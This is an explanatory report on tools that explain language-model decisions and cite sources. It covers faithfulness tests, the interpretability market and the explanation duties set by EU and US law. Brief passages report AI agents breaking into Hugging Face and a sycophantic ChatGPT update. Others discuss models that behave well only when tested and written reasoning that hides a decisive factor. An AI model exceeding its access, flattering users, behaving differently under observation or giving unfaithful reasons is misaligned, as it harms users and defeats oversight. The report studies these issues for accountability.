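# Tools that explain why language models decide as they do and cite their sources

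## What counts as explaining a language model's decision?

Explainability research studies why an artificial intelligence system produced a particular output. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI writing tools, vendors and researchers use "explanation" to mean several different things: links to source documents, reasons the model writes out, scores for how much each part of the input mattered, searches through training data, and measurements of the model's internal state. Some of these explanations identify what caused an answer, but others only give a reason that fits it, and readers usually cannot tell which kind they are seeing.

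### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In the notation of Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, the $i$-th token of a response is a draw from

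$$p(\,\cdot \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

where $C$ is the supplied material, $Q$ the question and $r_1$ to $r_{i-1}$ the response so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens gives the probability of the whole response.

The context and the weights determine those probabilities. The context is all the text in the model's input, such as instructions, the question, documents and search results. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusted gradually until the model predicted its training text well. They store the information the model can use without finding it in the context, which researchers call parametric memory. When the model runs, it passes the context through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The model uses the last of these lists to compute the probabilities for the next token.

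At this level, a decision is a comparison of scores. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) asked a model for mortgage decisions and blocked every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny. It treated the higher-scoring letter as the decision and the gap between the two scores as the model's confidence in it.

The people who build the model can see its whole computation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that a neural network is a complete causal graph, so researchers can inspect every step from input to output, overwrite any value and run the model again. But nobody wrote the steps as rules such as "refuse if debts are too high". The weights are unlabelled numbers, and even a small choice depends on many of them at once.

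van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, show how bad this gets. They studied one choice in a model with 8 billion weights: whether to add a citation marker after answering a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied activations from one run into the other to see which of them changed the model's preference for citing. No single component was in charge. Corrupting one particular attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, yet restoring any single head typically brought back only 10 to 30%. And that was a choice about typing a bracket.

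### A loan application, and five explanations of it

Suppose a bank gives its loan officers an assistant built on a language model. When an officer opens an application, software puts the applicant's file and the relevant pages of the lending policy into the model's context. Fetching documents for a model to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The file shows that debt payments take up 46% of the applicant's monthly income. It also lists a job, a postcode and a repayment history. Clause 4.2 of the policy rules out a loan when debt payments exceed 40% of income. The assistant recommends refusal, gives as its reason that the applicant's existing debts are too high relative to income, and cites clause 4.2.

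The applicant will want to know why the bank refused, and may have a right to know. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that US law requires creditors to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. The bank could offer five kinds of answer.

| Explanation | What it looks like here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
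| Citation | The reference to clause 4.2 | Which text backs this statement? |
| Written reason | The sentence about existing debts | What grounds does the model give? |
| Context attribution | A score for each sentence of the file and the policy | Which parts of the context influenced the output? |
| Training-data attribution | A ranked list of documents from training | Which training documents influenced the output, or resemble it? |
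| Reading of internal states | A measurement of activations while the model wrote "refuse" | What was the model computing at that moment? |

The model produces the assistant's citation and written reason the same way it produced the recommendation, one probable token after another. Nothing in that process requires it to use a record of how it arrived at "refuse". A written reason of this sort is called a self-explanation. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. It becomes part of the context and can affect what follows, but it can still leave out factors that influenced the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan case in which adding one sentence about the applicant's religion reversed a model's decision, while its reasoning mentioned only the finances.

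Context attribution explains a response without relying on the model's own account. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random subsets of sentences from the context, a technique called ablation, and record how the probability of the original response changes each time. They then fit a linear formula to the results, and each sentence's weight in that formula is its score. In one of their examples, 32 ablations were enough to score a context of 98 sentences.

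Causal training-data attribution aims to determine how the answer would have differed if the model had never trained on a given document. Retraining a large model once per document would take far too much computation, so practical methods estimate the effect. To study the model's internal states, researchers either copy activations between runs, as van Dort and Heuss did, or look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person can name, such as heavy debt.

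### Backing an answer and causing it

The word "attribution" has two meanings in this field, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports the output. The source must contain the same words, a paraphrase of them, or something from which the output logically follows. This test compares only the two texts, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model or a person had written it.

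Contributive attribution finds a source that influenced a particular model's output. Worledge and colleagues define it for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source. They add that the idea also applies to the context, where the comparison is with the output the model would have given without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure this second version. A contributive source need not agree with the output. If the assistant refused the loan because it misread a sentence in the file, that sentence contributed to the refusal even though it doesn't support it.

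A citation has support if the cited text backs the claim. Two older terms, plausible and faithful, apply to explanations in general. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The same problem arises in lending, where a fluent reason with no basis in the decision is more persuasive than the correct one, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of explanations for credit scores.

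Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. Anyone who could tell that an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also consider helpfulness poor evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Because any explanation simplifies, they expect none to be perfectly faithful and argue for measuring faithfulness by degree.

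The bank's citation may support the refusal without being faithful to how the model reached it. The model's training text presumably included many accounts of lenders turning away people with heavy debts, so it might well recommend refusal for this file even without the policy. With the policy in the context, it may still reach the refusal from parametric memory and then cite clause 4.2 because the clause matches. Or the postcode may have tipped the decision. An officer who checks the citation finds a limit of 40% in the policy and a figure of 46% in the file, so the citation passes whether or not the model worked from the clause.

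Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. In their example, a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that happens to agree. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Checking that a document supports the statement does not show that it had a causal effect. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found this gap in practice. In *Cited but Unused*, they traced between 1.2% and 15.7% of checkable claims to memory, depending on the model.

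The bank can see the difference when its policy changes. If it raises the limit to 50% next year, an assistant that works from clause 4.2 will start approving applicants like this one, while one that works from memory may keep refusing them.

### The intervention test

The bank can find out now, without waiting a year, by editing the clause in a copy and running the assistant again. Most experiments on faithfulness use some version of this test. They change the stated cause and hold everything else fixed, and the output should change if the explanation is faithful.

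Which input to edit depends on the claim being tested. Raising the limit in clause 4.2 to 50% tests the citation, while lowering the applicant's debt payments to 30% of income tests the written reason. An assistant's reason can be faithful even when its citation is not. For example, an assistant that refuses heavily indebted applicants from memory, without relying on the clause, would change its recommendation when the debt payments are lowered but not when the limit is raised.

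Replacing a fact often reveals more about where a model's answer came from than deleting it does. Abbas and colleagues argue that after a deletion, the model can often produce the same answer from the remaining passages or from memory, so the answer changes little, whatever originally caused it. They instead replace a value with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. The model reports the false value if it used the passages and the original value if it used its memory.

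Researchers also have to decide what counts as a change. A reversed recommendation is easy to recognise, but looking only for reversals misses smaller effects. Suppose that removing a sentence from the file cuts the probability of refusal from 95% to 60%. The assistant would still usually refuse, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues track the probability of the original response instead of waiting for a different one. Comparing exact wording has the opposite problem, because it counts changes that leave the meaning intact. Worledge and colleagues consider a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a training document led it to answer 3,475,000 metres, the new wording would make the same claim, so a measure that compares meanings would not count the document as a cause.

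A changed output is good evidence that the stated cause made a difference, though the explanation may omit other causes. An unchanged output is harder to interpret because, as Wallat and colleagues acknowledge, a model that relied on a document may draw on other evidence or memory after the document changes and still give the same answer.

### When either cause would have been enough

Suppose the applicant's file also shows three missed payments in the past year, and clause 4.5 rules out a loan after two. If only clause 4.2 is edited, the assistant still refuses because of the missed payments, and if only clause 4.5 is edited, it still refuses because of the debts. Testing the clauses one at a time therefore makes it seem that neither affected the refusal.

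Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, which Mueller borrows, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it. A related case is the backup cause, which takes effect only when the first cause is gone. The remedy is to change causes in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 clauses have more than a million. Mueller suggests searching step by step instead of trying them all, and running the test in reverse by adding a suspected cause where it was absent. For example, the bank could take an applicant with a clean file, raise the debts to 46% of income, and see whether that leads to a refusal.

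How often this matters inside a model is uncertain. Researchers have documented backup components in language models, but when Mueller wrote, nobody had shown components that were fully redundant at the same moment. More often, each component makes a measurable contribution.

Two common measures of faithfulness give opposite results in such a case. Sufficiency tests whether the model's score for its decision barely falls when only the evidence cited in the explanation is kept. Comprehensiveness tests whether the score falls a lot when that evidence is removed. Suppose the assistant's probability of refusal is 95% on the full file, 93% with only the debts, and 94% with only the debts removed. "Debts too high" then does very well on sufficiency, because the probability drops only two points, and very badly on comprehensiveness, because it drops only one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the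 two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the choice between them must depend on the explanation's purpose. An auditor checking that the stated reason was enough for a refusal would want sufficiency, while an applicant who wants to know what to fix needs something closer to comprehensiveness.

At least in rulebooks, a decision usually has overlapping grounds. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) encoded seven sets of rules, including the US rules for admission to public housing, and had language models explain refusals that the rules had produced. Of the 2,292 combinations of circumstances that lead to a housing refusal, 2,204 involve two or more reasons, each enough on its own. The count treats every combination as equally likely, so it is not a share of real applicants. In one case, a model told a family that its assets were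 over the limit. This was a real ground for the refusal, but the family also owned a suitable home, which the rules forbid as well. If the family only brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused again.

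## Who pays for explanations, and why?

When a family is refused public housing, it needs an accurate explanation, but the housing agency chooses and pays for the software that writes it. Banks and insurers would likewise be buying a tool whose output affects other people. Other customers want explanations for their own use, to repair a model or check its work, and they suffer the consequences themselves if an explanation is wrong.

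### The sales argument

In 2024 Y Combinator, an American startup investor, put explainable AI on its public list of ideas it wanted founders to pursue. A forum post, *Y-Combinator wants to fund Mechanistic Interpretability startups*, quotes the request. The request covered more than mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal computations. Y Combinator argued that a model has to be interpretable wherever "trust is paramount", and it offered to fund "new interpretable models or tools to explain the output of existing models".

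In its March 2024 launch notice, Guide Labs (2024), a company in Y Combinator's Winter 2024 batch, named medicine, lending and drug discovery as fields where experts want to know why a model gave its answer. When it announced its first large investment, the company described a customer in each field: a doctor who wants to understand a diagnosis, a loan officer who wants to check whether a model is relying on race or gender, and a biologist who wants to know why a model generated a particular protein sequence and to control the protein's properties. Guide Labs also told these customers that the explanations ordinary models give are, by default, entirely unrelated to their outputs. That claim is too broad, because a chain of thought can influence the answer that follows it.

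Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that AI companies lose business because their models are opaque. Most of the essay concerns safety, but Amodei also wrote that customers in finance and safety-critical work hold back because nobody can put firm limits on a model's mistakes, and that in mortgage lending the duty to explain decisions can rule a model out. He said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations, and advised competitors who didn't want this to happen to invest in interpretability too.

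Amodei, like Guide Labs, had a commercial interest in the argument, which has held up better for some uses than for others. Companies were not slow to adopt language models, as they should have been if opacity kept customers away in general. Contrary Research, which profiles startups for a venture capital firm, put the share of organisations using AI in at least one business function at 78% in 2025. Even Goodfire, which sells interpretability, notes in its February 2026 announcement *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that models write much production code and are used in the military while their decision-making remains opaque. The argument is more convincing for decisions that somebody has to justify, such as those on mortgages, where being right most of the time may not be enough.

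### Developers who want to find and fix faults

The companies that build models have the most direct use for a faithful explanation. When a model misbehaves, its developer can change the training data, retrain and test again, often without learning what was wrong. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, said in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that nobody understands the mechanisms by which models fail, "so no one knows how to fix them". Developers therefore buy tools that measure activations, label features and let an engineer strengthen or weaken them.

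A developer has little use for an explanation that merely fits a fault, because it will lead engineers to repair the wrong part of the model and the fault will remain. Developers are also hard to fool for long, since they can alter the part identified as the cause and run the model again. In its main example, Goodfire says it halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using readings of the model's internals as feedback during training.

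Auditors ask similar questions about models they did not build, such as whether a model treats two groups of applicants differently, or whether it would work against its developer's instructions if it had the chance. For them, a reassuring but unfaithful explanation is worse than none, because it can lead them to end an investigation early.

Scientists are a less obvious market. Some models predict the behaviour of DNA or proteins better than any theory, so a scientist might learn something by studying what the model has learned. Goodfire traces the idea to a paper by its co-founder Tom McGrath and others, who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. More recently, the company examined a model that Prima Mente built and trained on epigenetic data, which records chemical marks on DNA, and reported a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's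 disease.

Faithfulness matters less when an explanation is used to find a biomarker. If measurements from patients confirm the biomarker, doctors can use it whether or not the model relied on it, because the explanation only had to suggest where to look. But a biologist who wants to steer the model towards a different protein needs to know what the model relies on.

### Firms that must justify a decision

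The bank with the loan assistant needs a reason to give the applicant in its letter and a file to show an examiner. For the letter to be honest, the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it gives the actual cause of the refusal, because a reason and a clause that fit the refusal may not have caused it.

But the bank may have no commercial reason to want more than a plausible explanation. The applicant can't rerun the assistant with a different postcode, and a fluent reason probably prevents more complaints than an awkward one, whether or not it is true. So of all the buyers, a firm that justifies decisions to outsiders has the weakest reason of its own to pay extra for faithfulness. It has a stronger reason if a regulator tests the model or a court asks how the bank knows its letter was true.

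The loan officer in Guide Labs' example wants to find out whether the model relies on race, and for that the officer has to know what caused its recommendation. Passages from the lending policy that support the recommendation can't show what caused it.

### Professionals who must check sources

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sells lawyers a research assistant that answers questions with links to cases and statutes. A lawyer who files a brief is responsible for every case it cites, so the lawyer needs to know whether each case exists, is still good law, and says what the assistant claims. The lawyer can check the last of these by reading the case. A citation that supports the answer is therefore nearly enough for this buyer, even if the assistant didn't use the case to reach that answer.

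An assistant can cite a case that supports its answer and omit three that contradict it. Even a faithful citation would not reveal the omission, so a lawyer still has to search for opposing cases.

Doctors can check some diagnoses without an explanation of how the model reached them, but not others. They can compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient's chart and the medical literature, much as a lawyer reads a case. But a model that reads scans may have learned to recognise which hospital's scanner produced the image, and to expect disease because that hospital treats the sickest patients. The literature would support the diagnosis without exposing the mistake. Goodfire says that reducing such confounders is one aim of its work with partners such as the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

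### Goodfire's rise

Goodfire sells mainly to developers and scientists. Ho and Dan Balsam, former colleagues at a recruitment startup, founded it in June 2024 with McGrath, who had helped start the interpretability team at Google's DeepMind. According to Contrary Research, Ho had argued six months earlier that a company could grow faster than a non-profit, and that startups working on short-term safety problems would be well placed to work on long-term ones.

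Investors quickly raised their valuation of the company. Contrary Research gives the terms of the first two funding rounds, and SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) dates the third to February 5, 2026. The last figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November 2026.

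| Date | Event | Money raised | Value put on Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners | $7 million | Not given |
| April 2025 | Series A led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic taking part | $50 million | $200 million |
| February 2026 | Series B led by B Capital | $150 million | $1.25 billion |
| November 2026 | Report that OpenAI had explored buying the company | None | Over $5 billion |

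Torrence, reporting the third round for Bloomberg, put Goodfire's total funding at $209 million. Guide Labs raised $9.3 million, less than a twentieth of that, in a seed round led by Initialized Capital with Y Combinator taking part. When it announced the money, it had built a demonstration model with about a billion weights and was looking for selected organisations to test it. Everyone else could join a waiting list.

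Goodfire began selling Ember in December 2024, an online service that let customers inspect and adjust the features of two Llama models, whose weights Meta had released for anyone to download. Contrary Research lists three early users: the Japanese internet company Rakuten, and two firms that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, worked with Goodfire on Evo 2, its model of DNA. By February 2026 Goodfire also named Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic as partners. Its current product is Silico, a workspace for training and debugging models. Goodfire offers it to customers who request access, according to the company's *Build AI models the way you write software*.

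OpenAI's interest in Goodfire followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As OpenAI's staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about both a partnership and a purchase, The Information reported. Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the report that Goodfire declined to sell because it thought it could be more valuable some other way.

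The two companies did reach a smaller agreement. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations whose staff would work inside OpenAI, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to monitor training runs, debug models and help align them with what OpenAI intends. They will publish some findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. To Mowshowitz, this looks a lot like contract work.

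A developer that hires specialists to find faults in its models has reason to want true answers, but the public learns only what comes out afterwards. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the four assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access" and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

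### Is anyone buying?

Funding rounds show what investors expect customers to pay one day. Goodfire's announcements give valuations, partners and research results, but no revenue.

Goodfire's prices for Ember allow a rough estimate of its revenue from the product. Contrary Research reports that Goodfire charged $1.90 per million tokens for the larger Llama model and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that ran at the limit all year would use about 26 billion tokens and pay about $50,000. A thousand such customers would have brought in $50 million a year, but Contrary Research put Ember's users at "hundreds of researchers". Large customers may have negotiated higher limits, but sales of this kind cannot have been why investors valued the company at $1.25 billion. Contrary Research also says that Ember's traffic was nearly tripling every month in 2025, but it gives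 no starting figure, so the growth rate doesn't show how much traffic there was. The profile needs careful reading, since it dates Goodfire's first partnerships to before 2024, when the company did not exist.

Since then Goodfire has moved towards fewer and closer customers. It says it works "deeply and selectively" with teams building high-stakes or frontier systems. That may be a better business than selling tokens, but it is harder to judge from outside, because a partner may be a paying customer, a research collaborator or both. Goodfire's work with the Arc Institute is the best evidence of a lasting relationship. The two announced their collaboration in February 2025. That April the institute's co-founder, Patrick Hsu, praised Goodfire's tools for helping to extract new biological concepts from Evo 2, and Goodfire still listed the institute as a partner a year after the first announcement.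 Goodfire did not say in either funding announcement whether the institute pays it.

There is also little measured evidence of benefit. Early users of Ember reported higher scores on safety tests and faster searches for personal data, but Contrary Research gives no numbers for either. The halved hallucination rate is a large improvement, but it comes from Goodfire's own research, and a customer deciding whether to pay would want to know how much ordinary training would have achieved with the same effort.

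OpenAI's approach to Goodfire is the strongest sign of demand so far. OpenAI, one of the world's largest AI developers, had a serious fault it could not explain, and it considered spending billions on people who might be able to. But customers rarely try to buy their supplier, and Goodfire can't have many like OpenAI. Contrary Research warned in 2025 that leading laboratories could build such tools themselves or hire away the people who make them, and that groups such as EleutherAI give similar software away. Anthropic, a Goodfire investor, does its own interpretability research.

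Firms that justify decisions have been slower to appear as customers of either company. A practical obstacle is that a bank renting a model over the internet from OpenAI or Anthropic receives only text, without the activations that a tool like Ember needs. This could change if more firms run models themselves. Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups* for Winter 2027 asks for companies that help others own their models, and mentions regulated industries as the place where renting is most awkward. The same list has no request for explainable AI, a market Y Combinator advertised in 2024. That is weak evidence of lost interest, since Y Combinator describes the list as a fraction of what it funds.

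Lawyers already pay for legal research, and a tool that cites its sources with links they can check fits into that work. Because they pay for the whole service, the value of the citations alone can't be inferred from its sales.

### Would tests and logs be enough?

Most buyers could try cheaper methods first. The bank can keep a log of each application, recording the file, the policy pages the software fetched, the exact model version, the recommendation and the officer who approved it. It can also test the assistant on thousands of invented applicants, changing the postcode in half of them and comparing the refusals. Neither method requires looking inside the model, and the second applies the intervention test to many applicants at once.

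Logs and tests are hard to improve on for the bank's purposes. An examiner can use a log to see what information the assistant was given, and a test can show whether postcodes affect decisions across all applicants, which no explanation of a single refusal could establish. Lawyers need further explanation even less, because they can read the cited case.

Companies that sell interpretability reply that tests find only the faults somebody thought to test for. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users to an extreme degree and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update before release but learned of the problem from users. The example shows that output tests can miss a serious fault. It doesn't show that examining the model's internals would have caught it, and a test written specifically for flattery might have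 caught it for much less money.

Apollo Research, whose business is evaluating models, makes a stronger case against relying on tests of the finished product in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks depend on how a company monitors and controls its models, and that a model may detect that it is being tested. Only the last point favours reading internal states, because a model could pass by behaving well only when it detects a test. The first two are reasons for earlier tests and better logs, with outsiders allowed to see them.

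The need to see inside a model grows with the range of things that could go wrong. A developer training a general-purpose model can't list them all, and the model may behave differently in tests than in real use. A bank has a narrower question, about loans, and can test most of the likely answers. But it has to think of them first, and an applicant's file contains many details besides the postcode that nobody at the bank would suspect of affecting the decision.

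## What must companies explain by law?

A refused applicant can't run the bank's tests or read its logs, and often learns only what the law requires the bank to disclose. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation when software alone makes an important decision about them. The AI Act extends a similar right to some decisions that people make with software's help. In the United States, lenders that refuse credit must give specific reasons. None of these laws requires a company to describe the inside of a neural network. It is less clear whether a company can comply by giving a reason that fits the decision but did not cause it.

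### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This right mainly applies to decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In most such cases people can also ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

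The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted the phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) found that CK was not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told CK, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it added nothing after losing. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had said enough.

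CK went to court again. The Vienna court noticed that the information D&B had given CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, even though D&B had actually assessed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation seemed to describe a different calculation. A court-appointed expert wanted D&B to hand over CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that D&B had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

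The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is short and clear enough. But a company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation. For a credit score, the Court suggested, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

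That suggestion is close to the intervention test. The bank could follow the suggestion by telling the applicant that debt payments take up 46% of their income and that it would have approved the loan if they took up 40%.

The Court left the Vienna court to establish whether D&B's information was wrong. If the actual assessment differed from the one D&B reported, D&B must explain the difference and how it reached the actual result, so a clear account of a procedure it didn't use is not enough.

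The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret, and the Court found that incompatible with the GDPR. So the bank doesn't have to publish its model, but it can't refuse the applicant an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. Receiving the model's billions of weights wouldn't help the applicant anyway, because they are far from a concise explanation.

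Whether the GDPR right covers the bank depends on how closely its loan officers follow the assistant, because they make the final decision. In an earlier case, SCHUFA, the Court ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. If the officers nearly always follow the assistant, a court might well treat its recommendation the same way, although SCHUFA concerned a score that one company supplied to another. If they examine each file and often disagree with the assistant, the applicant probably has to rely on the AI Act instead.

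### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation makes based on output from a high-risk AI system. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews (2025). Article 86 applies to all of these uses except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

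Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, such a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, so the applicant would ask the bank, not the company that built the model. The bank would have to say that an assistant recommended refusal, what the officer did with that recommendation, and what the main grounds for refusal were, such as the applicant's debts. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, so it mostly matters for decisions in which a person played a real part.

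The start date for Article 86 is confusing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. For systems in Annex III, it moved the start date of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which hold most of the high-risk rules, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment left on the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. On this reading, applicants already have the right.

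That reading has two difficulties. First, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so until December 2027 a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. Second, the Act has a grace period for systems in use before the Chapter III rules start. The Act applies to operators of those systems only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this could exempt an assistant that the bank installs today and leaves unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities, such as a housing agency's, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment does not resolve these points for Article 86. A cautious bank would prepare to answer requests now, but before December 2027 an applicant can't be sure of winning an argument that the bank must answer.

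The delay doesn't affect the GDPR right, which already applies. The Commission's wider package includes proposed changes to the GDPR, but the rest of the package was not yet law when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Most of the many published interpretations of Article 86 are not legally binding. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual by Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center that an Austrian ministry commissioned, advises businesses on answering requests. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC is campaigning for this reading of the law, but a court may well agree with it because the Court of Justice gave the GDPR right the same purpose.

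Vendors benefit if the law is read strictly. VCCL's *EU AI Act Article 86* advertises a product that ties each explanation to "token-level and causal artifacts" and secures the evidence with cryptographic proofs, but Article 86 requires neither. Evidence about causes could help a bank defend its explanation against a challenge, but a bank that sent an applicant a score for every token would have the same problem as D&B would if it disclosed its formula.

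### Refusing credit in the United States

American law is more specific about the notice a lender must send to a rejected applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply whether a person or a program turns the applicant down. A lender generally has 30 days to send a notice that either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant they have the right to request them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

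The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. Under its official interpretation of the regulation, lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the bank could write "debt payments relative to income" without mentioning its 40% limit.

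Regulation B also includes sample letters with a checklist of common reasons. Under the Federal Reserve Board's version of the regulation, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, lenders do not satisfy the duty by ticking a reason they did not actually use.

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In May 2022 it said lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders using AI not to rely on the sample checklist when the reasons listed there don't accurately or specifically identify why they refused credit.

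The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a batch of 67 documents, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. In the withdrawal notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency called the decision "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. Consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), but a judge is free to disagree with the documents.

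*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes an apparent replacement, "Circular 2026-03" of May 2026. Its number and content are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that this may be a mix-up, and a lender would be unwise to rely on it without seeing the CFPB's own text.

The duty still applies because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The circulars were only guidance on how it applied to complex models. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notice of reasons. One abolished the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rules with a neutral-looking policy that disadvantaged a protected group.

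### Can the bank send the reason the model wrote?

Neither the EU provisions nor the American notice rules mention reasons written by a language model, so whether such reasons are enough has to be inferred from the wording. The bank's lawyer could argue that the assistant's sentence about existing debts is enough because it is short, clear and specific. The lawyer could add that the Court of Justice did not want CK to receive an algorithm, that American lenders need not say how a factor counted, and that Article 86 covers only the main elements. Loan officers also give reasons when they refuse someone, and nobody asks for evidence of what happened in their brains.

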